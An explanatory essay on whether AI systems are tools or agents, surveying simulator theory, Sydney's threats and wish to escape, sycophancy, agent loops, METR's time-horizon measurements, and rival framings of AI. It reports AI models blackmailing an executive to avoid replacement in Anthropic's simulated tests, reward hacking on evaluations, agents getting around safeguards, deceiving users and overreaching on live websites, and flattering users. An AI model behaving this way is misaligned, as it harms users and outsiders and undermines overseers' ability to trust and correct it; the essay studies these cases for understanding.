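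Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to an improvising performer who hasn't settled on a part, and illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot "thinks of" an object, answers the questions and finally names it. If the user regenerates the last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits all the same answers, because it never chose one at the start. Similarly, it may never have settled on a character, only on a range of characters that fit the conversation so far.

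A little arithmetic shows how that range can shift. Suppose that at the start of a chat the odds are 99 to 1 that the text belongs to a polite assistant and not to a hostile AI from science fiction. Suppose also that each exchange is twice as likely in the hostile character's story. The odds on the hostile character double every time:

odds after n exchanges = (1/99) × 2ⁿ.

After five exchanges its probability is about 24%, and after fifteen it is 99.7%. These numbers are invented, and no real conversation moves so steadily in one direction. But the chatbot's replies are part of the text it continues, so one odd reply makes another more likely.

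One weakness of this view is that almost any output fits some character. The view was also first developed for models that hadn't been trained on human ratings, and Shanahan and colleagues weren't sure it would still apply after such training. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, have since gathered evidence that much of it does. For example, when researchers train a model to write insecure code, it may also start to express a wish to harm people. Writing insecure code doesn't require such a wish, but a person who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious, so the training changes the character as a whole.

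Another of their experiments is harder to reconcile with the view that the model is a neutral simulator. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in the user's voice, in which a coin toss decided whether the task would be a harmless probability problem or a plan to poison a city's water. The model continued the message with the result that led to the harmless task 88% of the time, and with the other result 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the same network before its assistant training gave the two results roughly equal odds. So the assistant's preferences had influenced text that was supposed to be the user's. A neutral simulator would have kept the odds roughly equal, though this doesn't show that the network has secret aims.

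### Sydney

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot, internally code-named Sydney and built on an OpenAI model, to its search engine Bing. Fortune (2023) reported that Sydney had unsettled users even before the launch, and within days of the launch the new version was publicly unsettling users too.

One user asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot where the new *Avatar* film was showing. Willison (2023) recounts in *Bing* that the chatbot insisted the year was 2022, suggested that the user's phone might have a virus, and finally demanded an apology, adding that it had been "a good Bing". The chatbot also compared an Associated Press reporter to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, according to NPR's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'*.

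The best-known conversation was a two-hour exchange with Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times. Roose asked the chatbot about its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the repressed part of a person. Pringle (2023) summarises the transcript in *'I want to be alive 😈'*. The chatbot wrote that it wanted to be free and to "escape the chatbox", and listed destructive acts such as hacking websites and deleting data. Later it declared its love for Roose and told him that he wasn't happy in his marriage, and he tried unsuccessfully to change the subject.

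Shanahan and colleagues trace these replies to two stock plots that appear throughout the training text, the rejected lover and the AI that turns on people to save itself, rather than to the goals a literal reading would suggest. Roose's question invited the model to describe a hidden dark side, and it did. This explains why the declarations of love were so persistent within the conversation and why nobody reported Sydney pursuing Roose afterwards.

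Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* similarly explained, in plainer terms, that the model could become confused or take on the user's tone in sessions of fifteen or more questions. Soon afterwards, Microsoft limited chats to five exchanges per session and fifty per day. These limits reduced how long the system ran and how much it remembered, without changing the model's abilities. In the arithmetic above, they would stop the drift at 24%.

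Conversation length can't fully explain such replies, though. Marvin von Hagen, a student who had published the chatbot's confidential instructions, asked it whether it cared more about protecting its rules or about not harming him. It searched the web, found his posts, called him a potential threat and answered that it would not harm him "unless you harm me first". The reply opens with a greeting that the leaked instructions reserved for the start of a conversation, so the question and the search results were enough to produce it.

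Simon Willison, a software developer, guessed that Microsoft had relied on written instructions instead of training the model on human ratings. He inferred this from the existence of the instructions, which is weak evidence because a developer can use both methods. Training on ratings doesn't always help, either, and Shanahan and colleagues cite experiments in which some such training made models more likely to express a desire for self-preservation.

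The most important line in the leaked instructions for the argument about form factor is that Sydney's "action is limited to the chat box". Sydney could threaten to report von Hagen to the authorities, but it had no way to do so. Shanahan and colleagues warn that this protection disappears once a chatbot can send email or use a bank account, because a victim loses the same money whether the chatbot that steals it has a motive or is playing a part. Microsoft's post about the strange conversations mentioned that users had asked for Bing to book flights and send email.

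*Simulators vs Agents* argues that a chatbot's good behaviour may also come from the character it is playing, not from safe goals in the network. A chatbot that is polite for five exchanges has shown that it can play a polite assistant, but the same network can play other characters.

### Flattery, dependence and persuasion

A chatbot that can only write can still harm the person reading. The Associated Press reporter knew the chatbot couldn't think or feel, but its hostility disturbed him anyway. Roose wrote in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023) that he was "even frightened", though he is a technology reporter.

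Flattery follows fairly directly from training on ratings. Suppose the clerk from the late-invoice example proposes to threaten every customer with court, and 60% of the time raters prefer a reply that praises the plan to one that warns against it. By the formula above, the praising reply scores only 0.4 points higher. But a chatbot trained hard enough to maximise its score would praise the plan nearly every time, not 60% of the time.

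In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. The company's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, attributes the problem partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened other signals that had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt something was off, but tests with ordinary users looked good, so OpenAI released the update.

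The problem has shrunk since then but hasn't gone away. According to Anthropic figures quoted in Willison (2026), Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations in which people asked it for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Users can't easily check advice on these two subjects, and many would like to hear that they are right.

Marks and colleagues describe how such a habit could turn into something like a goal. If a developer trains a chatbot to keep users engaged, the network might learn to try different characters and keep whichever one holds the user's attention. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement, even if no single character did. This case is hypothetical, but it requires only a simple selection rule inside the network and no ability to act outside the chat.

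In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. The researchers randomly assigned the types of chatbot and conversation, but participants decided how long to talk, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use rather than the reverse.

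The most serious allegations concern Character.AI, where users talk to characters of their choice. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her fourteen-year-old son, who had talked with its chatbots for months. Other families brought similar cases. The company stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s in November 2025. In January 2026 it and Google agreed to settle with several families, including Garcia's, so no court decided at trial whether the chatbots had caused the deaths.

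Research on models' internal activity gives some reason to worry about such users in particular. Anthropic notes that a normally helpful model can slip into another character and amplify a user's delusions. Marks and colleagues cite a finding that emotional conversations can push a model's internal activity away from the pattern that marks the assistant character. People in distress may therefore be more likely than others to get responses from a character other than the assistant that the developer tested.

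There is better evidence on persuasion, because researchers can randomise it:

- Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, had 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discuss them with GPT-4 Turbo. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later.
- Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, set 900 people to debate either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic personal details about its opponent, it was the more persuasive debater 64% of the time, leaving out ties. Without those details it did no clearly better than a person.
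- Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 people in Britain. A conversation changed political views roughly 40 to 50% more than a written message by the same model did.

The last comparison is the most useful here because the model stays the same and only the form changes. Hackenburg and colleagues found that personal details added less than one percentage point to the persuasive effect, so it is doubtful that personalisation is the main danger. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. All three studies paid people to take part, and people who are free to close the window may be harder to persuade.

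### Barak's forklift

If a chatbot can be so capable without a lasting goal, perhaps intelligence does not require agency. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, argued this in *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (Barak, 2023). A person driving a forklift can lift more than a champion weightlifter, but the forklift has no goals of its own. Barak thought of GPT models in the same way, as general problem-solvers that provide intelligence to whoever uses them, whether a person or an AI agent built on top of the model.

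His argument rests on his estimate that 99.9% of the computing power went into next-token prediction, and that only a little further training turned the result into a chatbot or an agent. He expected this to continue because a training run with trillions of steps can't stop at each one to act in the world and wait for the result. He allowed that people would build agents and that agents would be useful. But he expected many of them to share the same kind of forklift, so he thought a world of competing agents was more likely than one dominant AI. He added that such a world might not be safer.

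One commenter agreed that prediction alone mostly produces intelligence without agency, but replied that the product "can very easily be turned into an agent" and that competition pushes companies to do it. The commenter cited AutoGPT, an early program that ran a language model in a loop. Barak accepted nearly all of this, but the two still disagreed about whether the 99.9% figure is useful for judging risk. The commenter had the better case, because the part that steers a system determines what the system does, even if that part is a small share of the cost.

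The figure is also dated. Programs can check mathematics and code automatically, so a model can practise on these tasks without waiting for feedback from the outside world. Marks and colleagues note that during 2025 developers greatly expanded the training that comes after a model learns to predict text. They found that the assistant character was still a good guide to models' behaviour that year, but they expect that much more of this training could give models aims that don't belong to any character.

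### Scoring the old predictions

In April 2023, Ben West compared the predictions of Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Branwen in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, and asked who had been right.

JP Addison, a commenter, thought that both sides were "fairly wrong". He said single systems had turned out far more general than the tool camp would have predicted, yet they were "extremely non-agentic", which surprised him. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed that they were non-agentic. He said that the models were predicting people, who are quite agentic, and that Sydney had tried to talk several users out of shutting it down. Addison answered that GPT-4 still needed coaxing to do things that a system of its ability should have managed easily.

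The simulator view makes sense of this exchange, since Habryka was describing a character and Addison was describing a system. Sydney pleaded as an agent would, but the system around it couldn't carry out a plan that outlasted the chat.

Another commenter, RobertM, thought the distinction was irrelevant to safety. He argued that if a system's plans are good enough to steer events, it hardly matters whether the system can carry them out itself. He added that people on the internet had already shown they would connect such a system to the world if its makers didn't. The second point has held up well. The first may be true of a system much cleverer than Sydney, but in 2023 Sydney couldn't carry out its threats because it was confined to a chat box.

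Addison's verdict was a fair description of AI in April 2023. It still holds that general ability arrived before much agency, which neither side had predicted. The rest described a stage that was already ending, and Addison himself wrote that he still expected agents to come. Karnofsky was right for a few years about the form in which people would encounter general AI, and Branwen was right that companies would then develop it into agents.

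In the same discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, offered the clearest test. He said he would be very wrong if, in five years, the most advanced systems were still basically autocomplete, unable to take long series of actions without people or to learn as they went, and this wasn't because people had agreed to slow down. The five years end in April 2028, but agents already work through long tasks alone, so his prediction has passed the test early.

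## Chatbots become agents, 2023 to 2026

Programmers began turning chatbots into agents within weeks of GPT-4's release in March 2023. Their programs were short and rarely completed a task. By late 2026, agents with the same basic design could complete programming tasks that take a skilled person about a working week, and some had taken actions on real websites that nobody had asked them to take. Most of the difference came from the models and how companies trained them.

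### The agent loop

Willison, who collects definitions of "agent", settled in 2025 on a language model "calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool in this sense is a function that the scaffold can run for the model, such as a web search, and has nothing to do with tool AI. The whole program fits in a few lines:

```
text = instructions + list_of_tools + goal
repeat:
    reply = model(text)
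    text = text + reply
    if reply contains no action: stop
    result = carry_out(action in reply)
    text = text + result
```

The model still only continues a text. When it writes an action in an agreed format, the scaffold carries out the action, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. Without the code that does this, the program would be a chatbot, which shows the model's reply and waits for the user.

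Suppose the clerk from the late-invoice example types: "Check whether Hartley has paid invoice 118, and send a reminder if not."

| Call | What the model writes | What the scaffold does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `find_invoice(118)` | Reads the ledger and adds "£2,400, due 3 March, unpaid" |
| 2 | `find_payment(2400)` | Searches the bank records and adds "£2,400 received 9 March, reference Hartly" |
| 3 | `mark_paid(118)` | Changes the ledger and adds "done" |
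| 4 | A sentence telling the clerk that Hartley has paid | Finds no action, shows the sentence and stops |

After getting the result "unpaid", the model looked further and avoided an embarrassing reminder, though no programmer had written a rule about misspelled names. People like agents because they can do this. But the clerk had asked only for a check and perhaps a reminder, and the third call changed the company's accounts. A chatbot using the same model could only have suggested the change.

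### Why AutoGPT got stuck

In March 2023, the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, which ran GPT-4 in a loop like this one. A user could ask such a program to write a pitch for a new company and send it to five investors. Toner and colleagues report that these early agents got stuck far more often than they succeeded. At their workshop in May 2024, they asked a newer agent to reserve a specific book at a specific library branch in Washington, and it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch.

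Small error rates compound over long tasks, as they do over repeated runs of the invoice agent. If each step independently has a probability e of ruining the task, an agent completes n steps with probability (1 − e)^n. With a 5% error rate, it completes a fifty-step task about 8% of the time. The chance of success falls to one half at roughly 0.69/e steps, which is about 14 steps for a 5% error rate and 69 for 1%. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore lets an agent attempt tasks about ten times as long with the same reliability.

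An agent can also correct its mistakes. If it corrects four out of five, a 5% error rate is effectively 1%. Early agents were bad at this because a mistake stays in the text, and a model trained to continue text tends to build on it, much as Sydney's odd replies led to more odd replies.

Early agents also ran out of space in the model's context window. The standard version of GPT-4 could read about 8,000 tokens at once, so an agent that added 500 tokens per step would reach the limit after about sixteen steps. AutoGPT could save notes elsewhere and look them up, but it might repeat work if it missed the right note.

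### What changed after 2023

Companies trained their models to use tools, including ordinary computer programs. In October 2024, Anthropic demonstrated a version of Claude that could operate a computer. OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator, which controlled a web browser and ran on a model built for that purpose. Models could also read much more text at once. By mid-2025, Claude could read 200,000 tokens, enough for 400 steps of 500 tokens each. That wasn't always enough, and Willison describes an Anthropic research agent that saved its plan to a separate memory in case the text exceeded the limit.

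The most important change was probably reinforcement learning on long tasks. Models first learn from text that mostly shows finished work, with few of the false starts behind it. In the newer training, a model attempts a whole task, such as fixing a bug in a program, and automated tests check the result. Training then makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. Since the model has to work with its own earlier mistakes, it also practices recovering from them.

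Reinforcement learning needs a way to tell success from failure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, credits the method with gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers. Choosing a good research direction is much harder to train, because success is hard to define and slow to appear.

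With automatic checks, a model that makes the tests pass without fixing the fault earns the same reward as one that fixes it. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend.

### How long a task an agent can finish

The best-known measure of agents' progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful ones take. It then has an agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve, which one can write as

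P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the time a person needs and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The value of h is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the curve predicts success half the time. If b were 1, for example, the agent would complete two thirds of tasks half that long and one third of tasks twice that long.

The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people. Agents usually finish them several times faster, so it doesn't show how long an agent can run on its own. The 50% success rate that defines the horizon is an average across tasks, and the chance of success varies from one task to another. GPT-5, for example, had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. So small mistakes that add up explain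 only some failures, and other tasks are too hard for the model.

The best horizon rose from about 50 minutes in early 2025 to about five hours by the end of that year. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that it would reach 24 hours by December. In March she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts had been much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about twelve hours. She didn't take that number literally, since its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR was running out of hard tasks. Even after it enlarged its collection in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more (METR, 2026).

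Reward hacking made time-horizon estimates even less certain. In its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. The estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours if attempts that involved cheating counted as failures, 71 hours if they were excluded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of the three figures reliable.

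METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and used much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task that models can finish doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year. Most of the human completion times for METR's new tasks are estimates.

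The growth rate is more trustworthy than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. METR (2026) also found that correcting one mistake in its analysis lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

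Doublings of the time horizon may not be equal steps in ability, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The bigger dispute is over how well the measure reflects ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate that agents reach 80% reliability only on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Extrapolating from METR's chart would give horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam derived those extrapolations from a separate index of general ability, so the exact ratios are unreliable, but other evidence also suggests that agents do worse on real work than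 METR's chart implies. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and judged none of the designs good enough to use.

Part of the disagreement is about what an agent should be able to do. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, said that agents "just don't work" and that making them work would take about a decade. Willison pointed out that Karpathy meant something like an employee who learns on the job, and that coding agents that ran tools in a loop were already good. Both views are reasonable given the 2026 results. Agents do long tasks well if someone can specify the task and check the result, but they remain unreliable at much of what an employee does.

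### Branwen's two predictions

Branwen predicted in 2016 that economic pressure would turn tools into agents, and that choosing actions would make systems more capable.

The first prediction has held up well. OpenAI offered Operator to subscribers paying $200 a month, and other companies soon sold agents of their own. Agents typically use about four times as many tokens as chats, according to Anthropic figures that Willison quotes, and customers accepted the higher costs. By early 2026, agents were doing significant engineering work inside AI companies, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

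But companies didn't remove people from every step. Operator often asked its user for confirmation, and in OpenAI's demonstration a person took over to enter the credit card details. Agents advanced fastest in programming, where automatic tests catch many errors cheaply. Because the tests caught some of the errors a reviewer would otherwise have had to find, companies lost less by removing the reviewer. This fits the rule that a human check is worth keeping as long as it prevents losses greater than its cost.

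The second prediction also has support. Reinforcement learning lets a model choose actions, see what happens and learn from situations that no human text describes, which is close to what Branwen had in mind. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January 2026 figures, put growth in horizons at about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold since. That timing fits the prediction, but it is only suggestive because models also improved in other ways over those years. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizable share of computing budgets, but the November figure is still tenfold a year.

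Even so, much of this practice took place in closed training environments, where a bad action damages only a copy of some software. A company could still sell the resulting model as a tool that proposes a plan and stops, but the model would need only a scaffold to become a good agent.

### Blackmail in a simulated company

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues), which tested what agents might do under pressure. The experiments gave sixteen models from several developers the job of handling email at an invented company. Each model had a harmless business goal and could send messages without approval. Emails in the inbox showed that the company planned to replace the model and, in some versions, that the company's new direction conflicted with the model's goal. Other emails showed that the executive behind the replacement was having an affair.

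Many of the models threatened to expose him. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict of goals, the blackmail almost disappeared. Telling the models not to do such things reduced the blackmail but did not eliminate it.

Critics rightly objected that the scenarios were contrived. The researchers had placed the secret beside the threat and left the model few other ways to protect its goal. The setup resembled the plot of a thriller, and on the simulator view the model may simply have continued the story in the predictable way. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

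One result is evidence against the idea that the models were just playing along with a test. When Claude Opus 4 first considered whether the situation was real, it blackmailed someone in 55% of the runs where it decided the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it decided it was a test. This isn't conclusive, because the researchers didn't control which judgement the model made. The experiments are still good evidence that these models could blackmail someone, but they don't reliably show how often any agent would.

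### Overreach on hard tasks

In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR later looked for evidence from real use. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and private information about how the companies used and monitored agents. METR combined this with incidents from public reports and its own tests, and put little weight on staged demonstrations of misbehaviour.

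METR's June 2026 progress report says that agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to finish the task or appear to finish it. Overreaching here means knowingly going beyond what the user intended, for instance by getting around a safeguard or using resources the agent wasn't supposed to use. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

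METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 25 cases that combine overreach with deception. In five of them, the agent took steps that could have fooled its user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from their logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. The list can't show how common such behaviour is because it doesn't count the runs in which nothing went wrong. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that in METR's tests, reviewers rejected as illegitimate at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

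These findings fit part of Omohundro's argument. Agents sought extra access and resources because these helped with a task, though nobody had programmed them to. Unlike his chess machine, they didn't seek power that would outlast the task. A model could learn this narrower habit without any wish to survive, from training that rewards finishing hard tasks by any method that passes the check.

The evidence is limited because the four companies could leave the project silently and withhold private details. METR also admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it can report only what someone noticed. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It warned that a sharp fall in visible misbehaviour could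 mean that models had learned to avoid detection.

The Hugging Face attack prompted OpenAI to build a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its permitted target. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, the rate fell from 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI may well have trained much of this behavior away, but one test can't show whether GPT-6 Astra would behave as well when it saw no sign that it was being tested.

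### Unintended actions on real websites

In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its own agents had affected outsiders. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* covers actions that Claude took on live websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases Claude ran into a restriction and found a way past it when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

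In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). The police system marked the tip as spam, so it apparently misled nobody. Anthropic took two months to find and report the tip, a delay the police called unacceptable.

The case shows that an agent doesn't need advanced capabilities to bother strangers. Haiku is Anthropic's small, cheap model, and filling in a web form takes little skill. Claude was taking part in Anthropic's own testing and work, so the case also shows that an evaluation can cause the kind of accident it is meant to help prevent. Minor incidents like this can't prove that agents will cause a catastrophe, but they show that unauthorised actions also happen outside invented companies.

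### Stopping short of full autonomy

One response is to limit how much control people give AI systems. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) grades systems by how much of a program the model controls. At the lowest level, the program only prints what the model writes. Higher up, the model chooses between paths a programmer laid out, or picks a function and its inputs. The next level is the agent loop, in which the model decides what to do next and when to stop, though people still decide which functions exist. At the highest level, the model writes new code and runs it.

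Mitchell and colleagues argue that people face more risk as they give up more control to AI agents. When a model runs in a loop, one wrong answer can lead to a series of other mistakes. They accept that autonomy has benefits and recommend semi-autonomous systems, which keep some human control. Their evidence comes from earlier research and product descriptions, not experiments, but METR's incidents fit their general claim.

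It is unclear what the proposal would forbid. It defines a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and execute its own code "beyond predefined constraints". Coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex routinely write and execute code. If the definition covers them, the proposal would ban some of the most useful agents on the market. If it exempts them because they work within set limits, then safety depends on whether they stay within those limits, and many of METR's incidents involved agents that knowingly crossed them.

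The line may also be in the wrong place. An agent can send a false tip to the police with only a loop and access to web forms, both of which are below the top level. A rule limiting which websites an agent may use could have prevented the Philadelphia incident, but a ban on running new code might not have.

### An AI without agency

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to build powerful AI that isn't an agent at all. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. One part generates theories that could account for the data, and another answers questions by weighing those theories:

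P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory),

where the sum runs over all the theories. Suppose a customer hasn't paid, and the system gives a 70% probability that the customer is short of cash and 30% that the invoice went to the wrong address. A reminder to a new address would bring payment 10% of the time on the first theory and 80% on the second. The system would put the chance of payment at 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8, or 31%.

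Chatbots learn to imitate people and then to please raters. A Scientist AI would instead try to explain why a person wrote each sentence in its data. If this worked, the system would have no assistant character to abandon and no reward for flattery. Researchers could use it to study scientific questions. They could also use it as a guardrail that estimates the chance that an agent's proposed action will cause serious harm, so that ordinary software can block actions that are too risky.

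The objection, which Tallinn made to Karnofsky, is that a simple loop would be an agent if it repeatedly requested the best action and carried it out. Branwen's economic argument suggests that companies would want to build such a loop.

Defenders can reply that the goal would at least come from the person who built the loop, not from a hidden aim the model picked up in training. That would be a real improvement and would make access rules easier to rely on. But the agents in METR's incidents mostly overreached while pursuing tasks people had given them. A loop that picks the action most likely to succeed would find many of the same shortcuts, unless it also checked each action for harm and blocked those that were too risky.

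The guardrail would then have to be very accurate. If it allowed any action with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious harm, an agent that took a thousand independent actions just under that limit would have a nearly 10% chance of causing serious harm. A stricter limit would help only if the system could estimate even smaller probabilities correctly, and serious accidents are too rare to provide much data to check those estimates.

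## Tool, agent or social technology: rival pictures of AI in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 the old argument about tools and agents had moved from forums to television, the journal Science and the US Senate. Experts told the public that AI was an agent, a tool, a normal technology, a future workforce of AI researchers, or a social technology like the printing press and the market. Each description comes with a forecast and supports certain safeguards. Arguments about the description are often disagreements about the forecast, though some are only about words.

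### Harari's agent and Margaryan's tool

The historian Yuval Noah Harari said on the US television programme The Daily Show that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent". He called it the first technology that can make decisions and invent ideas by itself, and warned that it could take power away from people. If he is right, AI could become dangerous without a malicious user, because people leave more and more decisions to it. The obvious safeguard would be to reserve some decisions for people.

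Anoush Margaryan, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, rejected this in *AI is not an agent* (August 2025). She reserves the word "agent" for something that acts with forethought and intention, regulates its own conduct and reflects on it. She thinks machines can't currently do this, so any power that seems to pass to them really passes to the people who design and control them. She also objects to calling AI a "collaborator", because collaboration requires partners with comparable moral responsibility.

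Both descriptions fit the late-invoice agent. It is an agent in Harari's sense because it offered customers payment plans that nobody had mentioned, but not in Margaryan's, because it can't be held morally responsible for offering them. Harari's claim that AI is the first technology to make decisions is doubtful, since trading programs were placing their own orders long before chatbots existed.

Margaryan's most useful claim is that the company is responsible for the payment plans. She also says that AI *should* remain firmly under human control, but calling a program a tool doesn't put anyone in control of it.

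### A normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, had published a more detailed version of the tool picture with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society gradually. They view AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and think this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

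Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast depends on the delay between a new ability and its use in important work. A company has to turn the ability into a product, and then hospitals, courts and banks have to decide to rely on it. The AI Futures Project's critical reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, quotes several of their examples. One is a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Another is self-driving cars, which took more than two decades because developers had to make them safe on easy roads before trying harder ones. Narayanan and Kapoor also note that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

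They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both predictions can be tested, but the persuasion experiments with chatbots don't settle the second because they measured changes of opinion rather than harmful actions.

They favour safeguards familiar from other software, namely audits, monitoring, and no more access than a job requires. They also want defences at the point of attack. For example, they would rely on mail filters and browser warnings more than on a model that refuses to write fraudulent emails, since a fraudster can make the request look innocent. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* extends this into a case for resilience, meaning many defences spread across society. The alternative, nonproliferation,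 depends on a single barrier to keep dangerous AI out of most people's hands.

The AI Futures Project objects that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, when the boldest ones determine how fast AI is adopted. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in making clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals deciding to adopt it. The difference in form explains much of this. A hospital has to buy a sepsis program, connect it to its records and train staff, but a doctor can open a chatbot in a browser. The study is good evidence against slow adoption in general, but weaker evidence that people will soon let AI make important decisions alone, because these doctors could still ignore the advice.

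### A workforce of AI researchers

The same month, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a much faster future. Its scenario has two endings, one in which developers slow down and one in which they keep racing. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

The scenario depends on a feedback loop in which AI companies automate programming and then the rest of AI research, and the automated researchers build better ones. In the scenario, the companies reach superintelligence, meaning AI with ability far beyond that of any person, within a year of fully automating programming. Nearly all of this can happen inside the companies, so slow adoption of AI by hospitals and banks matters little.

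Amdahl's law, which Branwen applied to human approval, helps explain the two teams' disagreement. Here the limit is the share of research time spent on work AI can't speed up. If that share is a half, research can at most double in speed, but if it is a hundredth, research could become up to a hundred times faster. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the share to remain large, because much valuable knowledge comes from trials on patients, companies or whole economies, which society won't let anyone rush. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, expects AI to need less and less data. It points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so learning to drive doesn't have to take two decades.

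The project agrees that monitoring and restricted access are useful for early systems, but expects these measures to fail against an AI far more capable than its supervisors. It compares the problem to that of an intelligence service, which protects its computers but also has to worry about whether its own employees are spies. The project therefore gives priority to alignment, which means training AI to have the aims its developers intend.

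The comparison is convincing if an AI has lasting aims that conflict with those of its owners. METR's incidents, in which agents overreached to finish a task, are only limited evidence of such aims. But a company that waits for clear evidence might get it too late to act.

### A relative of print, markets and bureaucracies

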